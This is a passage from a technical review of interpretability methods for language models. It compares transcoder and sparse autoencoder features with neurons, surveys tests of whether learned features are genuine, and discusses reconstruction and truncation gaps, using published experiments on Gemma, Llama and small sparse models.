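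Even relatively small neuron circuits can be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also selected connections between neurons in the verb-agreement circuits, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. They say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe neurons.

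A graph of neurons can still lead to useful findings. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced one in Gemma 3 27B to find neurons behind expressions of distress, which the model tends to produce when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They used Claude Haiku to review the top examples of about 100 candidate neurons at each of four positions, and kept 41 that seemed related to emotion. When they multiplied these neurons' write vectors by −4, the share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66 to 31 percent. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

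The 41 neurons vary in how well they fit their labels. Neuron 7312 in layer 41 responds to "apology", "apologies" and "apologize" and promotes the same words, so its inputs and outputs both fit one concept. Neuron 6957 in layer 31 is labeled "emotional markers", but its strongest examples include the time of an event in Cleveland and a date stamp, and the word it promotes most is "credit".

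## Tests of whether a unit is genuine

A unit is genuine if the model uses it in its computation and it is not just an artifact of the analysis. Neurons are part of the model by construction, so the question is mainly whether learned features are genuine. A transcoder, for example, only has to predict a layer's output, so its features may not correspond to anything inside the layer.

Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on cats and dogs and writes the same vector for both. A transcoder could describe it with one feature for cats and another for dogs, each writing that vector. Both features would be monosemantic, and together they would predict the neuron's output exactly, but the neuron doesn't distinguish cats from dogs. A neuron that fires on an unintelligible mix of tokens is still genuine, because later layers receive its output.

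Being genuine is different from being interpretable, so a test of interpretability can't establish that a unit is genuine. The intruder test, for instance, depends only on which texts activate a unit. Paulo and Belrose call the usual scores for written descriptions of units "entirely correlational", because these scores may miss a unit's effects on the model's output.

### How large a cosine chance can produce

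The most direct test compares the weights of transcoder features with those of neurons. Both have read and write directions, so one can compute the cosine between a feature's direction and the corresponding direction of every neuron in the layer, and keep the largest. Interpreting this value requires knowing how large it would be by chance.

In d dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least τ with a given one is at most exp(−dτ²/2), a bound that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, apply to SAE features. Among N random directions, the expected number that reach τ is then at most N·exp(−dτ²/2). This equals 1 at

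τ = √(2 ln N / d)

which is roughly the largest cosine that N random directions will produce. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after splitting by sign, and its stream has 2,560 dimensions. The natural logarithm of 20,480 is 9.93, so the chance level is √(19.85 / 2,560), or about 0.09. Even the best of the 5.4 billion pairs between these units and a transcoder's 262,144 features would reach only about 0.13. In smaller models the chance level is higher. For 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions, it is 0.27.

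The formula holds for directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, but trained weights are not spread evenly. If they effectively used only 100 of the 2,560 dimensions, the chance level would rise to 0.45. Shared components also raise the chance level. If one common direction supplied a quarter of every vector's squared length, two otherwise unrelated vectors would have a cosine of 0.25.

A shuffled baseline deals with both problems because it keeps the real weights and breaks only the correspondence being tested. For example, one could swap the write vectors among a layer's neurons and count how many features still match a scrambled neuron on both sides. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used such a baseline in *Sparse Transformer* when they compressed a layer of 8,192 neurons into one of 1,024. They predicted each new neuron's weight vectors as a weighted average of the old neurons'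 vectors. The predicted and actual vectors had a typical cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Random directions would average zero, so the 0.15 reflects structure the weights share, and only the excess over 0.15 is evidence for the specific prediction.

Two directions can differ substantially even when their cosine is far above chance. At a cosine of 0.7, only 49 percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. A feature halfway between two perpendicular neurons has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a cutoff of 0.7 would count it as a match for both.

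### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that attribution graphs built from transcoders and from neurons often contained near-identical nodes, with similar top examples and connections. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in stricter versions) with those of the same neuron. For a gated neuron, they use the effective directions described earlier, so a feature can match either the positive or the negative half.

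They chose the cutoff from the data. When they plotted every feature's best read cosine against its write cosine, most transcoders showed a tight cluster of features with high values on both, separate from the rest. The boundary of this cluster ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across transcoders.

Requiring a match in both the read and write directions matters. One check used features whose write direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a neuron's, whatever their read direction, and tested whether the neuron's activation predicts when the feature fires. For features with a read cosine between 0.5 and 0.7, ranking tokens by the median neuron's activation placed a token where the feature fires above one where it doesn't only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For read cosines between 0.7 and 0.85, the figure was 98 percent. This favors 0.7 over 0.6 as the cutoff.

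Shabalin and Piotrowski's main finding, from 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, is that neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. With the 0.7 cutoff, averaged over the second half of each model, this holds for seven of the 13 transcoders, and the share ranges from 14 to 59 percent. Neuron features make up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, 4 to 31 percent in the same layers, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of attribution graphs, they made up at least 40 percent of the nodes for eight of nine transcoders and about 38 percent for the ninth.

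A typical neuron feature in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. This may explain why many learned features look cleaner than neurons. A feature that copies a neuron but has a higher threshold keeps the neuron's strong activations, which are its most interpretable, and drops the weaker, mixed ones.

### Training the transcoder again

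If a feature reflects something in the layer, a second transcoder trained from different random weights should find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose showed that most of the features SAEs learn differ from seed to seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the experiment on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using transcoders that keep 64 features per token. A feature counts as recurring if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other run is above 0.7 on both the read and the write side. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

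| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

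Nearly all neuron features recur across transcoder runs, but very few other features do. Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only doubles the number of recurring features, to 22,000, which is close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. Recurring features account for only 30 percent of activations in the narrowest transcoder and 14 percent in the widest, so most activations come from features that another run would not reproduce.

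Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on the same layer's output. They trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed, and counted an SAE feature as a neuron feature if both its directions had a cosine above 0.5 with one neuron's write direction. Across the two SAEs, 83 percent of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2 percent of other features.

The pattern is much weaker in JumpReLU transcoders, which keep every feature above a learned threshold instead of a fixed number per token. One with 262,000 features had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't establish Shabalin and Piotrowski's broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer. They have no explanation for the other recurring features.

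Some genuine structure may also fail to recur across training runs. Gemma 3 4B has features that fire at particular distances from the start of a line, which helps it predict line breaks. Distance varies continuously, so one training run might place features at 20, 30 and 40 characters and another at 25, 35 and 45. The two sets would not match, though both would describe something the model tracks. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise this possibility after finding two features that match the same neuron but peak at slightly different positions.

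The line-position features also show that matching units by their activations alone can mislead. Seven of the eight cleanest features in layer 20 track a single neuron's response to position. The eighth has a broad response curve that correlates above 0.7 with those of 462 neurons, but its read direction is not close to any of theirs.

Another test is whether neurons themselves recur across models that different teams trained separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, did this for the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. They ran each pair of models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and matched two neurons if each was the other's most highly correlated partner. The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent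 of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matches. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size, so the matching procedure alone doesn't create the pattern.

The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues suggest that neurons dominated by one important concept recur across models, whereas neurons that mix several concepts mix them differently in each model. Most neurons have no match in another model, but each is part of its own model's computation, so a unit can be genuine without recurring elsewhere.

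### Comparing responses to small changes

A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly for the wrong reasons. The layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output, helps to detect this. For a transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, the feature's write direction multiplied by its read direction:

J_TC = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

Treating the two matrices as long lists of numbers, one can compute the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's.

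Comparing Jacobians can reveal differences that prediction error misses, as a layer with two neurons shows. One neuron reads and writes (1, 0) and the other reads and writes (0, 1), so the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix whenever both are active. Suppose they always fire together and equally strongly in real text, so every input has the form (t, t). Suppose also that a transcoder has one feature that reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1), and another that does the opposite. Its output is also (t, t), so it matches the layer on all real text. But raising only the first coordinate of the input would raise the layer's first output and the transcoder's second, and the cosine between their Jacobians is 0.

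A feature that blends several neurons can score as well on this measure as a copy of a single neuron, provided it blends the same neurons in its input and its output. In the same layer, a feature that reads and writes along (1, 1) has a Jacobian cosine of 0.71 with the layer, and so does an exact copy of one neuron.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobian of the Gemma Scope transcoder and that of the real layer. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. They found the same pattern in the late layers of all six Gemma Scope transcoders they tested. When they kept as many of the layer's most active neurons as the transcoder had active features, the neurons' cosine similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

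This is stronger evidence than recurrence because it compares the transcoder with the layer itself instead of with another transcoder. The Gemma Scope transcoders are also JumpReLU transcoders, a type in which many features recur without matching a neuron. If the recurring features in those transcoders behave like the other non-neuron features, training can reliably reproduce features that don't respond to changes as the layer does.

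But a Jacobian describes only small changes. A feature that captures what happens when several neurons switch on together could be accurate for large changes and still add little to the Jacobian. Even the neuron features leave most of the layer's Jacobian unexplained, since a cosine of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of its squared length.

### Movement from the random starting point

Read directions start out random, so a feature whose direction has barely moved during training owes much of that direction to chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a transcoder with 262,000 features that keeps 64 per token, and compared its starting weights with its weights after 15,000 training steps. The median cosine between the initial and final read directions was close to zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the others, compared with a typical magnitude of 0.02 for unrelated directions in this space.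 Almost a quarter of the squared length of a typical non-neuron feature's read direction was left over from its random start. Neuron features fire more often and so receive more updates, but this didn't fully explain the difference.

Part of the result follows from the definition of a neuron feature. A random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to every neuron. If a feature's final direction still has a cosine of 0.8 with its start, its cosine with any neuron can be at most about 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It would fail the 0.7 cutoff even if training had added only one neuron's direction. What remains of the random start also prevents the feature from recurring across runs. Two such features from different runs, with the same learned part but different random starts, would have a cosine of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

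Shabalin and Piotrowski present recurrence, Jacobian alignment and movement from initialization as three independent pieces of evidence. Judging by the arithmetic, recurrence and movement seem closely linked, and both seem to partly measure how far training has progressed. Results from their JumpReLU transcoder are consistent with this. Most of its active features, including the non-neuron ones, turned well away from their starting directions, and transcoders of this type are also the ones with many recurring non-neuron features.

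### Removing the features for addition

A more direct test is to remove a feature's contribution and see whether the model's behavior changes. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a 16-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write into the same subspace and found 87 in a dictionary of 131,072 features, more than in either of the other two dictionaries they tried. Of these, 63 had write directions that closely matched that of one of the 28 neurons, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The other 24 matched less well and had read directions unlike those of the neurons.

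| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |
| the 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |

Removing all 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder has captured most of what the layer contributes to addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the effect to the 63 well-matched features and regard the other 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, because removing those 24 alone had no noticeable effect. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing only the 63. Removing either set alone may leave enough of the signal for the model to add correctly, so testing the 24 separately may understate their importance.

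The experiment also can't show that the 87 features are the right way to divide up the subspace. Each removal subtracts a vector from the real layer's output, and the researchers chose the features because they write where the 28 neurons write. Removing any set of features that covered the same output would probably do similar damage, however the set divided that output among its features.

### What matches and mismatches leave open

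The number of neuron features depends on how researchers train the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature's read direction at that of a randomly chosen neuron, plus a little noise, instead of at a random vector. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose read direction had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron's from 11 to 92 percent. Training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore describe a layer about equally well even when the features of one resemble its neurons much more closely.

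A high read cosine is weak evidence in a transcoder that started this way, because training may have left the feature where it was. The write cosine is more informative because write directions started at zero and had to be learned. The share of features with a write cosine above 0.5 still rose from 12 to 93 percent. In a similar run, however, 69 percent of features did not meet a stricter threshold of 0.6 for both cosines. In a mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen 3.5, some features kept a neuron's read direction throughout training but never acquired its write direction.

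The absence of a match is just as hard to interpret. In the earlier example of the word "red", a transcoder feature wrote roughly the sum of four neurons' write vectors, and such a feature may describe something the model does with those neurons together. To see how common this might be, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked which neurons are active when a feature fires. In several transcoders for the same layer, the neuron closest to a feature was among the 128 most active on about 64 percent of the tokens where the feature fired, and at least one of the next three closest was active on about 75 percent. For a single neuron, the rate expected by chance is around 1 percent. Most features in these dictionaries are not neuron features, so many of them must be related to small groups of neurons, but this doesn't prove that the model treats each group as a unit.

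A match with a neuron also doesn't show how many concepts the unit represents. For example, the unit that nearly copies the neuron for "red" and "transparent" would pass a cosine test but fail a test of monosemanticity.

### Models in which the answer is known

All these tests evaluate learned features without knowing the correct ones. Training a model whose units are already sparse makes it possible to compare learned features with a known answer. The language model in *Sparse Transformer* keeps only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer active per token. The layer's output is therefore the sum of eight known write vectors with positive weights, which is the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders assume.

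Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of this model's five layers, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every neuron i with write vector vᵢ, they found the closest learned write direction rⱼ, and then averaged the cosines over all N neurons:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ)

The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The chance level for this many directions in 256 dimensions is 0.27, so the SAE was above chance but still far from the correct answer. A perfect solution was possible, with the SAE's write directions equal to the layer's. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output with an error of only 3.8 percent of the variance, compared with 1 percent for the transcoder, so a small error does not guarantee that the directions are correct.

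Korznikov and colleagues argue that a transcoder is less likely than an SAE to learn convenient but wrong features, because it must reproduce how the layer turns inputs into outputs. When they changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them, the transcoder still scored at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE in every configuration. This suggests that its advantage did not come only from having the same form as the layer.

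An average of 0.709 could mean that most neurons have a perfect match and the rest have none, or that all of them have a mediocre one. The average also excludes learned features that match no neuron, so a dictionary could recover every neuron and still contain many artifacts. Neurons are also easier to recover in a layer with only eight active per token than in the layers of most language models.

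Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on an ordinary layer. They trained a new feed-forward layer with the same gated design and width to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. An exact copy would have been a perfect solution, but only 73 percent of the original neurons had a match above 0.7 on both sides. With a quarter of the width, the figure dropped to 6 percent.

Some neurons in the original layer had no match in the quarter-width imitation, but other neurons there approximated their effect. For example, one original neuron fires on the opening bracket of an aside. No neuron in the imitation had similar weights, but several punctuation neurons, mainly one that responds to dashes, together pushed the output in the same direction at about the right times. Missing neurons are therefore partly a failure of training and partly a sign that a narrower layer can approximate a neuron's effect without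 containing the neuron.

Artificial data allows the same comparison for SAEs under harder conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per input, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, that design recovered 99.9 percent and the other three almost none.

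### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another way to check a score is to apply it to something that can't contain learned structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies of them with random weights. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the features fire.

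In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, although the gap was wider in small models. A control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding scored close to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because, although they learn nothing, they preserve which token they received, so an SAE can find easily described features such as "fires on the word 'table'".

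Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In the random networks, most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. The study establishes that a good description score isn't evidence that training put the feature there. It doesn't show that the features of random networks are artifacts, since they may describe those networks correctly.

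In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. In one version they froze the SAE's read directions at random values, and in another they froze its write directions. In a third, they let the write directions change but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third version imitates what they saw in normal training, where an SAE had reached most of its final accuracy while most of its write directions were still close to where they began. The table gives results for SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

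| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Write directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Write directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Read directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Written descriptions scored 0.88 for the sparse autoencoder that stayed close to its random start and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection. In the editing test, researchers transfer feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

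Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, and that these scores therefore can't establish that features are meaningful. They are right about the scores, but "match" is too strong. No single baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure. Across all their experiments, the trained SAEs were significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on detection and editing, and in every comparison on variance explained.

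The most successful baseline is also only partly random. A write direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction that proves useful in training, six times the chance level for a dictionary of this size. Training can also change the read directions freely. Fixing the read directions is a harder test because it determines in advance what each feature responds to, apart from a threshold. In that version, only about 30 percent of features had description scores above 0.7.

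Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail, and they did not test transcoders. The baselines still set a useful minimum, because a score supports a dictionary's features only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a partly random dictionary.

The table sets out what each test can and can't establish.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
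|---|---|---|
| High cosine with one neuron on both the read and write sides, compared with shuffled weights | a chance resemblance to the neuron | whether the neuron is monosemantic, whether the feature started there, and whether unmatched features are real |
| Recurrence with a new seed | dependence on one random start | whether both runs learned the same artifact |
| Jacobian alignment | correct predictions that rest only on correlations in the text | how the layer responds to large changes |
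| Movement from initialization | a direction that is mostly leftover noise | whether the new direction is one the model uses |
| Ablation | irrelevance of the removed output to the task | whether these features are the right way to divide that output |
| Comparison with known units | a method that misses units even when they exist | whether the method works as well on ordinary models |
| Comparison with a random network | a score that needs no learned computation | whether the model uses the individual features |
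| Comparison with a partly random dictionary | a score that random directions can also reach | which of the trained features are genuine |

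## Whether end-to-end training removes the reconstruction gap

Even a dictionary whose features are all genuine can leave out part of what a layer computes. The reconstruction gap is the difference between the layer's output and that of its sparse substitute. Some researchers try to close it by training dictionaries on the model's final predictions. Others hope to avoid it by building models whose own units are sparse. Both groups call their approach "end to end", but the two approaches have different problems.

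### Two ways to measure the gap

One measure compares vectors. If y is the layer's output, ȳ its average and ŷ the substitute's output, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect copy scores 0, and a substitute that always returns the average scores 1. A worse substitute can score above 1.

The other measure compares predictions. Researchers put ŷ in place of y, run the rest of the model, and compare the new next-token probabilities q with the original probabilities p, using the KL divergence:

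KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, and it is zero only if the predictions are identical. Many studies report a related number, the increase in cross-entropy loss. This loss is the model's average error in predicting the actual next token.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a layer's output has two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10, and later layers ignore it. The second is 1 or −1 and determines whether the model gives "is" a probability of 88 or 12 percent as the next word. All four combinations are equally common, so the total variance is 100 + 1 = 101. If the second coordinate is 0, the model gives "is" and "are" 50 percent each.

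| Substitute | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| copies the first coordinate, returns 0 for the second | 1 / 101 = 1% | 0.33 |
| copies the second coordinate, returns 0 for the first | 100 / 101 = 99% | 0 |

The first substitute matches the vector almost perfectly but loses everything that matters for the prediction. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAEs have this bias because their training considers only activations, so they tend to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output.

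Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the SAE's input predicts about half of the error vector, so the errors of real SAEs are not random noise. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same contexts poorly, so a wider dictionary alone is unlikely to close the gap.

### How the error enters a circuit

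A circuit built from learned features has to put the missing part somewhere. The method of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which the forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* describes, expands the model's activations into features plus an error term:

y = Σ z_f d_f + b + ε, where ε = y − ŷ

Here z_f is a feature's activation, d_f is its write direction, b is a bias, and the vector ε is the circuit's error node. The library *circuit-tracer*, which builds attribution graphs, computes the direct effect of every active transcoder feature, error node and input token on the other features and on the next-token scores.

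For example, if a layer outputs (3, 4) and its transcoder predicts (3, 1), the error node is (0, 3). A later neuron that reads only the second coordinate gets three quarters of its input from this node. The graph would correctly show a strong connection, but not what information the connection carries.

Adding the error term ε makes the reconstruction exact for any dictionary, even a random one, because ε is defined as whatever the dictionary misses. An error node counts as one node no matter how much it contains, so a circuit can have few nodes even when its error nodes account for much of the computation. Arora and colleagues allowed such nodes in their SAE circuits for verb agreement.

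### Dictionaries trained on the model's predictions

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to reduce the KL divergence directly. They inserted the SAE's output into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and adjusted the SAE, but not the language model, until the final predictions came close to the original ones. The table shows three SAEs with similar sparsity, all fitted to the residual stream before layer 6. Without an SAE, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139.

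| What the SAE learned to match | Active features per token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| the vector at layer 6 (ordinary SAE) | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| the final predictions | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| the final predictions and the vectors at later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 |

Training on predictions removed more than half of the loss increase, but a substantial part remained. It also took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

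The SAE trained only on predictions was much worse at reproducing the model's vectors, at layer 6 and at every later layer. Many different vectors can lead to the same prediction, so the SAE may have reached the right prediction through computations the original model does not use. Consistent with this, a second training run learned quite different features. The third SAE in the table was designed to prevent this problem. Its errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE, and its features were at least as easy to describe.

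Later work reduced the compute needed for this kind of training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the loss increase by 20 to 50 percent and usually worked as well as training on predictions throughout. Several other corrections brought similar gains, but combining them added little, so they were probably all fixing the same error. Results on interpretability benchmarks were mixed. For SAEs with a ReLU, single features became better at detecting concepts, but removing features became less effective at correcting a classifier's bias.

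*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and makes small changes to the language model's weights. This also brings the predictions made with the SAE inserted closer to the original model's, but the SAE's features then describe a slightly different model.

When several layers have substitutes, the gap in predictions can be small even if each substitute is inaccurate, because their errors can cancel. Suppose two layers should each add 1 to some coordinate, but their substitutes add 3 and −1. With both substitutes in place, the total is still 2, so the final prediction is unchanged. But replacing only the first layer gives a total of 4, and replacing only the second gives 0.

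Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found errors of this kind in practice. They replaced all four feed-forward layers of a small language model with transcoders trained on its final predictions. Some transcoders learned from clean inputs, the vectors that the original model would have passed to each layer, and others learned from inputs that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The researchers tested each group on both kinds of input. The original model's loss was 2.71.

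| Inputs during training | Loss increase on clean inputs | Loss increase on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on inputs with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. If each transcoder had copied its layer accurately, the kind of input would have made little difference. A low KL divergence under the training conditions is therefore weak evidence that any one transcoder describes its layer accurately.

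Testing more combinations of real and substitute layers during training should help. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this with a "bridging loss", which passes the vectors from the first few layers of one version of the model through the remaining layers of the other and penalizes any change in the predictions. A 32-layer model has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such combinations, and this loss covers about 64.

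### The case for native sparse units

In the second sense of "end to end", researchers use no substitute. They build the language model itself from many small units, let only a few run on each token, and train everything together to predict text. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) argues for this design and presents a model with 262,144 experts per layer. The forum post *Interpretable by Construction* describes a similar project, based on one-neuron experts, as a bet and reports that the current models do not yet have single-concept units.

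The argument has three premises:

1. Learned substitutes leave an error.
2. The error affects the model's behavior.
3. A model's native units sum exactly to the layer's output.

If all three are true, native units have no reconstruction gap and avoid the harm it does.

The first premise has strong support. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* examined middle layers, where SAEs left 30 percent of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 41 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. A transcoder for Gemma 2 2B left 36 percent unexplained.

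For the second premise, Park and colleagues inserted Gemma Scope SAEs into Gemma 2 2B and ran eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The average score fell from 57 percent to 47 percent with SAEs for the feed-forward outputs, and to 34 percent with SAEs for the residual stream. Guessing would score about 32 percent, so the model lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing with the residual-stream SAEs. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions would probably do less damage, but results from Braun and colleagues suggest they would still do some.

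The third premise follows directly from writing a layer's output as a sum over its neurons, or over its experts weighted by the router.

### What an exact sum does not show

The argument is sound but limited, because its third premise is true of every feed-forward layer, including those with polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fires on both recipes and tax law adds aᵢvᵢ to the output in either case, and the sum is exact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* also reports a perfect explained-variance score for a transformer with random weights, which has learned no concepts.

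The contributions would still add up to y if the neurons were grouped into arbitrary pairs or the whole layer were treated as a single unit, so the exact sum is not a reason to prefer individual neurons. One possible reason to prefer them is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

The sum is also exact only if it includes every unit. Nobody can read an explanation with 10,000 terms per layer, so a readable account keeps some set S of units and drops the rest. Its error is

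y − Σ_{i∈S} aᵢvᵢ = Σ_{i∉S} aᵢvᵢ

This truncation gap can be large even when each dropped unit is nearly inactive. Suppose a layer has 10,240 neurons whose write vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. For one token, 64 neurons have activation 5 and the other 10,176 have activation 0.3. The expected squared length of the output is the sum of the squared activations. The strong neurons contribute 64 × 25 = 1,600 and the weak ones contribute 10,176 × 0.09 = 916. Dropping the weak neurons therefore removes 36 percent of the expected squared length.

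Real layers lose even more when the cutoff is strict. Keeping only the ten most active neurons explained 16 percent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 24 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs explained 70 and 59 percent in the same layers, but they were not limited to ten features, so the comparison is uneven.

Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem with a different kind of unit. Their method splits a model's weight matrices, rather than its activations, into simple parts and a remainder that together sum to the original weights. With all the parts in use and the remainder left out, the small model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. When they kept only the parts the method marked as important for each input, about 205 per token out of roughly 10,000, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training. Unlike the end-to-end transcoders, these parts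 performed about equally well on clean inputs and on inputs with earlier errors, which is an advantage of using pieces of the model itself.

Truncation is less of a problem for a model with built-in sparsity than for a dense one. In the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, only eight neurons are active per layer at each token, so a list of their contributions is both short and exact. But the gap can return when researchers explain a whole prediction. With five layers and a prompt of 50 tokens, this model has 8 × 5 × 50 = 2,000 neuron activations, and a readable circuit would have to leave most of them out. Sparsity also restricts what the model can compute, so some of the error removed from the explanation may reappear in the model's own predictions.

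### Pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B

How much the truncation gap matters depends on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, treating positive and negative activations as separate units. At first, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always returning the average output.

They suspect that the high FVU comes from a normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each feed-forward layer. This step rescales its input to a standard length, so it can magnify an incomplete output. If the pruned and full outputs have the same length after rescaling and a cosine similarity of c, the squared error is 2 − 2c times the squared length of the full output. At c = 0.4, the error is 1.2 times that squared length, even though the pruned output points in roughly the right direction.

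Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction for each layer, with a matrix W and a bias b applied to the pruned output. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the FVU stayed substantially higher. They saw the same pattern in other models. Adding terms to the correction, including a direct connection from the layer's input, lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence.

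The correction is less drastic than it may sound, because a linear map can act on each neuron's contribution separately:

W Σ aᵢvᵢ + b = Σ aᵢ(W vᵢ) + b

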